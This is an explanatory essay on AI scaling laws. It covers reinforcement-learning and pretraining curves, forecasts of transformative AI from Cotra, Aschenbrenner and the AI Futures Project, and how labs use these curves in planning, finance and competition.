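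The S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours was accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they extrapolate only two- or threefold, compared with at least 10,000-fold for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

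### What raises the ceiling

Some changes to the method raised the estimated ceiling, while others mainly helped the model approach it faster. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so the team treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for turning marks into corrections | Much higher ceiling |
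| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger pretrained model | Higher ceiling, and better than the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its training compute |
| Writing new answers continuously instead of in separate rounds | Similar ceiling, faster progress |
| Three ways of rescaling the marks | Little difference |

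This division depends on the rest of the method. The team combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time. Most of these runs reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. More precise arithmetic, which had raised the ceiling a lot at first, now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one.

Small experiments can also favour the wrong method. Runs with small batches were ahead early on, but runs with large batches overtook them. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the early part of each run and compared the projected ceilings. This works only if training stays stable, and their original training method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

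### How pretraining changes the reinforcement-learning curve

Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to a fixed pretrained model, so it does not show how more pretraining would change the curve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess, where even small models can learn to play and a program can check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

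From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using four model sizes, they derived a joint formula:

success = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the success rate at that reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL. The formula sets no upper limit on the success rate, so Shen and colleagues use it only for the part of the curve before the success rate levels off.

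Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher success rate after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and success rate had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The slope of improvement had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

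Small compute budgets were best used mostly for pretraining, because a weak pretrained model gained little from reinforcement learning. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning in the 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32%.

This is the most direct evidence that pretraining loss still matters when later training produces much of the visible progress, but it comes mainly from small models trained only on chess moves. The team found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. All the copies came from one run, so loss and the amount of data changed together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

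### Straight lines, S-curves and other tasks

Choosing between a straight line and an S-shaped curve is hard before a run levels off. The figures below come from an invented S-curve that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 65%, and from a straight line that meets it at compute values of 0.3 and 3.

| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
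| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 61% | 66% |
| 100 | 65% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 113% |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a 14-billion-parameter model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both the straight line and the S-curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

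Reinforcement learning can appear to help or hurt a model depending on the score used. Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the single-attempt rate usually rose while the 1,024-attempt rate fell, especially in mathematics. For example, a model that solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1% will almost certainly solve both within 1,024 attempts. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0%, the average single-attempt rate rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

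The opposite can happen on tasks where the original model rarely succeeds. On a planning task called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised the success rate for a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the rate of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues show that training could produce both patterns just by changing how often the model chooses strategies it already has.

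### More attempts at the same question

A model can use more compute on a question by reasoning longer or by trying repeatedly, and repeated attempts can produce their own power law. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Over a large set of problems, however, those still unsolved after k attempts are mostly ones the model solves less than about once in k attempts. If the share of problems with a success rate below s is proportional to s^β, the overall failure rate falls as k^−β.

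*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analysed how training affects this exponent in a simplified model in which only the final layer learns. More training data raised the exponent until it reached a limit set by how the problems vary in difficulty. Halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts at an exponent of 0.5, but only twice as many at 1. Levi therefore recommends spending compute on training until the exponent is near its limit, and on more attempts after that. The analysis assumes a perfect way to recognise a correct answer, which is realistic for some mathematics and code but not for most questions.

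### Ord's estimates

Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the gain from reasoning models came from longer answers. In his example, reinforcement learning gave a modest boost when answer length stayed the same. It also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which helped much more. Developers pay for those tokens every time someone uses the model.

From the slopes of the o1 charts, he estimated that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model reason three times as long. Matching a hundredfold increase in answering time would take 10,000 times as much training. A later OpenAI chart was roughly consistent with this estimate, showing AIME accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training across o1 and o3.

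Ord then compared reinforcement learning and answering time with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that increasing pretraining compute a hundredfold helps about as much as increasing answering time a thousandfold. By his ratio, reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold to match either. One likely reason is that pretraining corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single score for thousands of tokens. Ord estimated that pretraining provides more than 10,000 times as much information per operation.

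Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because it started from almost nothing. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75%, according to Khatri and colleagues. Once the two stages use equal compute, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over.

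The millionfold figure is very rough because it multiplies several uncertain ratios, one of them taken mainly from a single mathematics competition. Published comparisons also combine the effects of several changes. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* lists techniques that improved the models of 2024, including better data late in training, synthetic examples, and feedback from people and other models. If such changes also helped o3, extra reinforcement learning contributed even less than Ord's ratio implies. But the ratio may not apply to newer methods. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by changing the arithmetic, and Shen and colleagues found that the slope depends on pretraining.

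Another objection is that long answers can become training data. A developer can let a model reason at length about hard problems, keep the answers that pass a check and train a new model on them. The developer then runs the long reasoning only once, and the new model keeps some of its benefit. But when Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger model, one got worse on all the other kinds of task they tested, while the other improved on some and declined on many.

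### What these curves mean for pretraining loss

These curves differ in kind from the scaling laws for pretraining, which usually compare many separately trained models. Khatri and colleagues' curve follows one model through one training run. A larger model or a higher limit on answer length can raise the curve's ceiling, whereas the irreducible loss in pretraining laws is meant to describe the data.

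Success rates also have to stay between 0% and 100%, so the slope depends on how hard the test is. Suppose ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds of success by four on every problem. Success rises from 1% to 4% on a very hard test, from 20% to 50% on a moderate one and from 90% to 97% on an easy one. The underlying improvement is the same, but the extra compute looks far more valuable on the moderate test than on the other two.

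In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz writes that pretraining loss misses "at least half the picture" because it leaves out later training. Pachocki of OpenAI defends the measure, arguing that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later methods mostly draw them out.

The chess experiments partly support Pachocki. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% probability, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Whether promoting such a rare move draws out an ability or creates one depends partly on how those terms are defined.

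Pretraining loss is best read as a measure of a model's starting point for later training. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that, among models trained on similar data, the one with the lower loss will usually do better after the same reinforcement learning. Comparing finished systems also requires knowing how much reinforcement learning each one received and how long it reasons before answering.

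## Scaling laws as evidence in forecasts of advanced AI

A loss curve contains no dates. To turn one into a forecast of advanced AI, a forecaster has to argue in steps:

1. Compute will keep growing at some rate.
2. As compute grows, loss will fall along the fitted curve.
3. As loss falls, models will gain abilities.
4. At some level of ability, AI will count as transformative.

Scaling laws describe only how loss changes, so forecasts of advanced AI also need evidence about money and chips, benchmarks, and what it takes to change the world. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. It focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

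### Branwen's extrapolation from GPT-3

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* focused mainly on compute and abilities. In 2020 he put GPT-3's training cost at about $5 million, a lot for a research group but trivial for a government, and expected developers to scale up by another 100 to 1,000 times. GPT-3's loss had stayed on the scaling curve, and he believed that falling loss must eventually bring human-like reasoning. He gave no date for this, and left open whether the 2020s would bring a "sigmoid or singularity".

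Branwen was right about compute, since four years later Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with about 120 times as much as GPT-3 had used. But in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrongly considered it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organisations' research philosophies, let alone start an arms race. He also noticed that GPT-3's scores on standard benchmarks gave little hint of how inventive its writing would be. This complicates his own extrapolation, because a forecaster in 2019 who knew GPT-3's loss exactly would still have missed much of what made it interesting.

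### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" did produce dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra estimated how much compute such a system would need to train, then worked out when a developer could afford it. The estimates based on neural networks went roughly like this:

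1. Take an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs, and adjust it modestly for how good AI designs were in 2020.
2. Work out how many parameters a network running at that speed would have, using the ratio found in the most expensive networks of the time.
3. Use an empirical scaling law to find how much training data a network of that size needs.
4. Multiply by the compute for each piece of data, which depends on how long the model must act before it can tell whether it did well.

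Cotra called the length of time in the last step the effective horizon. Her median estimate of the compute required ranged from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so going from tasks judged every second to tasks judged once a year is enough to account for the whole range.

The choice of scaling law accounts for little of the uncertainty in an estimate that spans seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues' rule for avoiding overfitting is that data should grow as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters. Under that rule, a model 100,000 times larger needs about 5,000 times the data. Later work suggests that data must grow in proportion to model size, so the same model would need 100,000 times the data, which is 20 times more than under the first rule.

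Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast in 2026 and found that its main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. By Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold, because physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold and better algorithms made it 3.0 times as productive. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate for a transformative system because she thought a narrow benchmark would be easier to optimise. Later research instead found faster gains on harder tasks, where researchers had not yet found the easy improvements.

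Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at a constant 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into a later version of Tom Davidson's model, the forecast for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the approach was sound and one number was wrong. The growth rates are evidence for that view, but the 2030 date is not, because it only matches what many forecasters currently believe.

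The writer Nostalgebraist complained early on that the elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers. He suspected the wrong number, the continued fall in the price of computing, but he also flagged the estimate of algorithmic progress.

### From loss to text that passes for human

Cotra needed the brain as a yardstick because a scaling law does not say what loss would be low enough. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed to get the threshold from the loss itself. If a trained expert can't tell a model's work from a person's over a long enough stretch, then the model can do whatever the person was doing. Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* calls the length of that stretch the model's k-performance. The approach, which Epoch AI named the "direct approach", rests on a standard result about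 weighing evidence. In simplified form:

1. A judge reads a text and compares the probability that a human would write it with the probability that the model would.
2. On human text, each token adds an average of ln(P/Q) to the evidence, where P is the true probability of the token and Q is the model's. If the floor of the scaling law really is the entropy of the text, this average equals the reducible loss, R.
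3. A judge who starts undecided and wants odds of 99 to 1 needs evidence of ln 99, or 4.6. An ideal judge therefore needs about 4.6/R tokens.
4. A human judge misses most of the clues and needs s times as many tokens, where s is a slowdown factor.

This gives

k = s × 4.6 / R

At a reducible loss of 0.2, an ideal judge needs about 23 tokens. A target text length determines the loss a model must reach, and that loss determines the compute required. The table uses Epoch AI's corrected Chinchilla fit and a text of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a research paper.

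| Slowdown factor, s | Reducible loss needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ideal judge) | 0.00046 | 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 0.0046 | 2 × 10³² |
| 100 | 0.046 | 6 × 10²⁶ |

Each tenfold change in the judge's skill changes the compute required about 400,000-fold. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, a change of that size moves the forecast date by more than five years. *Now this is forecasting*, a breakdown of the method on the Effective Altruism Forum, also identifies the slowdown factor as a sensitive input. It finds that correcting the Chinchilla fit brings the forecast forward, which makes sense because the original exponents would require nearly 3 million times the compute for each tenfold increase in length.

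Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, because a model might automate a job without imitating the people who do it. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the work, described its output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the bound with projections of investment, chip prices and algorithms to produce dates, which Epoch AI presents as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict.

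The bound now looks very loose. OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 on the company's code began to solve open mathematical problems. If the lowest achievable loss on that code is between 0.50 and 0.65, an ideal judge could tell the model's predictions from human code within about 20 to 40 tokens. The comparison is rough because it relates pretraining loss on code to later performance in mathematics, but it suggests that a model can gain important abilities long before it can imitate humans perfectly.

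The bound might also be invalid. Under an ideal judge's standard, the law has to hold until the reducible loss is hundreds of times smaller than in any run used to fit it. If part of the fitted floor comes from the network's limits rather than the text, as in Henighan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, R never falls to zero and no amount of compute reaches the target.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

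In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this kind of argument to a wide audience with a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He measured progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. He estimated that larger training runs added about half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms about another half. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year.

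Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which meant teaching a model to reason step by step, use tools and work as an agent on long tasks. He compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to a preschooler becoming a bright high-school student. He expected a jump of similar size by 2027, and thought models might then be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

His growth rates agree well with Epoch AI's figures of 3.6-fold and 3.0-fold. The sources of progress fit his account less well, because most of OpenAI's visible improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 counts as unhobbling, the part of his count least supported by measurement. His comparison with school ages also depends on a judgement about how useful models seem, and someone else could draw a different trend line through the same models.

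### Forecasts that leave loss out

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, now estimates abilities without going through loss at all. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They combined three measures:

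- The length of coding task, in human working time, that models can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this.
- How much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.
- The revenue of the leading AI developer.

The group had mainly measured progress by task length, but nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his required length from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

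The group gives the speed-up the most weight. In the simple version of the model, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially until engineers work about 20 times as fast as they would without AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months. With these values, the speed-up minus 1 grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows the results for other starting points.

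| Present speed-up | Arrival if it doubles every 5 months | Arrival if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of the range in a METR study) | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 (average in an Anthropic staff survey) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

METR thought its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The staff survey's figure is probably too high. All three measures gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence because he picked the parameters for all three himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the group's existing views may have influenced such choices.

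Forecasts had already changed by November. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported that the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, which alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

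Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They reached this conclusion partly by extrapolating several quantities separately:

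| Quantity extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up for each point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods depend on data from one company, some of it reported by its own staff, so they overlap heavily. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher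 in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

The group's model still contains something like a scaling law. It assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But the group writes that treating training compute as the single quantity that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the milestone could arrive without any further fall in pretraining loss.

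Pachocki of OpenAI still uses loss as evidence in his forecasts. He wrote that pretraining research could see an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027, by analogy with OpenAI's sudden results in mathematics. He acknowledges that the fields differ in an important way, because deep learning relies more on experiments. Unlike a proof, which only has to be checked, a new training method has to be tested, which takes chips and time.

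### Ord's objection: very poor returns

Toby Ord accepts that loss falls predictably and objects to the price. In *The Scaling Paradox* he defines accuracy, a, as the reciprocal of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 then means that the compute required is

C = k × a²⁰

where k is a constant. The corresponding power is 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3. Better algorithms, in Ord's view, reduce k and leave the power as it was. He adds in his essay for Forethought that Hoffmann and colleagues' results look even worse, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes.

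A power law with a floor produces that bend, so the bend doesn't show that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, is falling more slowly. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the corrected Chinchilla fit implies that the compute required grows as about the 5.6th power of accuracy, not the 20th. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 50 times the compute, rather than a million times. That is still expensive, but developers have achieved increases of that size more than once.

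Ord gives the main reply to his own argument, which is that small improvements in quality could raise financial returns steeply enough to justify compute that grows as the twentieth power of the improvement. If returns rise faster than compute, each extra unit of compute earns more than the last, which would help explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Pachocki makes a related claim that smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the loss floor. He offers no measurements to support it, though success on long chains of reasoning can behave this way.

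Revenue gives a rough measure of the commercial returns to scaling. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they estimate that the index currently rises by about 15 points a year. Physical training compute has grown more slowly, by about 3.6-fold a year. Better models don't account for all of the revenue growth, because companies also found new customers and devoted more of their chips to serving them. Still, the comparison shows that a small exponent in the loss curve is a poor guide to commercial returns. Revenue may not keep rising this fast, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect growth to slow.

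### Sutskever, LeCun and other routes

Some researchers doubt that lower loss leads to human-level ability. Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who divides the field's recent history into an "age of research" from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI.

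Their strongest evidence is how little experience people need to learn a skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. LeCun's alternative is a network that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel, combined with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. One such model from Meta let a robot move objects it had never seen. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the idea, so he has a commercial stake in being right.

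This objection is consistent with a falling loss curve, because a model could predict text better every year and still need far too much data to learn a new job. But it is weaker against current forecasts than against the 2020 scaling hypothesis, because today's systems also rely on reinforcement learning, tools and time to reason. LeCun could be right that scaling alone is insufficient, and scaling combined with these methods could still automate most research. Sutskever's description also fits some of the evidence, since OpenAI credits the recent fall in its loss to long-term research as well as to investment in compute.

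Doubts about language models do not necessarily mean that advanced AI is further away. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed Cotra's dates, arguing that researchers would look for a new approach if the existing one would take until the 2050s. Ord notes that human learning proves more efficient methods exist. If someone found one, developers could immediately run it in the data centres already built for language models.

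### How long compute can keep growing

These forecasts also depend on the supply of compute, where the recent record is mixed. Josh You of Epoch AI considers a hundredfold larger model every two years unrealistic. He told the publication Transformer that one every three years might be feasible, although that still requires compute capacity to grow nearly fivefold each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost five years.

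Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a 2.6-fold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by about 16%. If algorithms also become three times as efficient, the reduction is about 31%. Loss would therefore keep falling, though more slowly, if hardware growth slowed but algorithmic progress continued. But algorithmic progress may itself depend on hardware, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

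Adding physical compute alone also looks insufficient to reach some of the older compute estimates. Cotra's lowest median for a neural-network anchor is about 200 times the compute of the largest compute-optimal run that Villalobos and colleagues thought public human text could support. A developer would have to close the gap with better algorithms, repeated or generated data, or learning from experience, and the original scaling laws don't describe any of these.

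### What the scaling laws support

Scaling laws directly support the step from compute to loss. The support is strong for extrapolations of a few hundredfold with a fixed training method, such as Marin's, and reasonable for the 10,000-fold extrapolation behind OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. It is weak for the millions- or billions-fold extrapolations in the direct approach, where the result depends on the exact value of the loss floor.

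Scaling laws don't predict how fast compute will grow, though they have influenced its growth. Ord suggests that the laws impressed Sutskever and Dario Amodei because they showed that a company could spend thousands of times more before the gains ran out. Companies then spent the money, so the compute trend that forecasters extrapolate exists partly because people believed the laws. If investors stopped believing that lower loss was worth paying for, the trend could end even if the laws still held.

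Forecasters mostly rely on benchmark studies to get from loss to abilities. These studies can predict scores on some existing tests over modest ranges, but they can't predict abilities that have no test. Forecasters base the threshold for transformative AI on comparisons with brains, on imitation of human experts, or on judgements about when companies would replace their staff. These choices can affect a forecast more than any scaling exponent. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and largely the same data to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070.

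## Scaling laws in laboratory strategy and in regulation

Companies that train large models use scaling laws to decide what to build, and whether it is worth the price, before they know how good the model will be. Legislators have also relied on scaling laws when treating the amount of compute used to train a model as an early sign that it may be dangerous.

### Planning a large run

Pachocki of OpenAI writes that loss on held-out text has been the company's main measure of pretraining progress for years. To plan with this measure, a developer first compares designs on small runs. In the invented figures below, design B starts worse than design A, but its reducible loss falls faster.

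| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, design A | Reducible loss, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10²¹ | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10²⁵ (extrapolated) | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A developer who tested only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would choose design A, which would need about 4.6 times the compute to match design B's loss in the large run. Testing one design at all three smaller budgets takes 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so testing a hundred designs takes only about 1% of the large run's compute. But at 10²¹ FLOP the designs differ by only 0.02 in loss, and Kaplan and colleagues saw differences of that size between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Developers therefore need to repeat runs or test more sizes before they trust a difference in slope.

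After choosing a design, a developer can use fixed-compute experiments to decide how large the model should be. Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model this way.

The forecast also helps engineers notice faults during the large run. At 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.911. If a mistake in the data or the code raised the loss by 0.5%, to 1.921, a healthy run could reach that loss with about 57% of the compute. Marin's forecast for its largest model came within 0.2%, so a developer with an equally good forecast would have reason to investigate a 0.5% gap. The engineers have to compare the run with others at the same stage of training.

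### From predictable loss to predictable returns

Scaling laws help managers justify the price of a training run. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would lower the loss from 1.911 to 1.879. To forecast a profit, a company would also have to know what the model will be able to do at the lower loss and how much customers will pay for it, and guess how soon a rival will offer the same thing more cheaply.

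The large models of 2024 show that a model can match its predicted loss exactly and still be a poor product. If SemiAnalysis is right, Claude 3.5 Opus scaled as Anthropic expected, but the company chose not to sell it. Understanding AI points out that smaller models were catching up quickly at the time. Google described its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro as roughly equal to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest earlier model, and later reported that the small Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $4 per million output tokens, about a nineteenth of the price of Claude 3 Opus.

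More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose founders include Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, three of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The table takes its 2025 figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) and its 2026 figures from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

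| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Spending on compute | $7.3 billion | almost $9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 160% | 55% |
| Operating loss | $8 billion | $0.7 billion |

Anthropic earned 3.5 times as much in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025, while spending only about a fifth more on compute. This is good evidence that better models can pay for themselves. It is weaker evidence that reducing model loss is profitable, because the compute figures include the cost of serving customers, and the models customers buy have also had later training.

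The financial return on scaling also depends on how a lab's models compare with its rivals'. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's revenue grew "only" 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and attributes the slower growth to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. Growth could have slowed this way even if the models' loss had followed the predicted scaling curve exactly.

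The company has nevertheless made commitments on the assumption that rapid growth will continue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. The total equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic can't cancel most of its agreements for data-centre capacity. It would still owe that money if demand fell short, even if it had forecast model loss accurately.

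Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet are making a similar bet and may invest up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Only part of the computing capacity this money buys will be used to train models. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that investors have begun to doubt whether such spending will bring returns fast enough.

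Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo goes further, claiming that AI has brought American companies outside the technology sector no financial payoff at all (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). His claim is compatible with Anthropic's growth, because customers can pay for AI before they profit from it, though they are unlikely to do so indefinitely.

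### Competition between laboratories

Companies that believe in the curves can end up competing harder, because each can predict what its rivals could build by spending more. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion in profit, and each is considering a training run that costs $30 billion. If only one goes ahead, it builds a better model and wins 90% of the market. The table shows what one company earns in each case.

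| | Rival does not train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not train | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Company trains | $60 billion | $20 billion |

Each company earns more by training, whatever the other does, but if both train, each earns $20 billion instead of the $50 billion it would earn if neither did. These invented figures assume that better models don't enlarge the market. If the new models doubled it, each company would earn $70 billion, and both would be better off than if neither had trained.

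Companies would compete even without scaling laws, but the laws remove one reason for caution, the doubt that a larger training run will work at all. 劉 writes in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, a Taiwanese report on the technology companies' results in April 2026, that the companies consider investing too little a far more serious competitive risk than investing too much. On the day Meta raised its planned spending for 2026 to as much as $145 billion, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that the company had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

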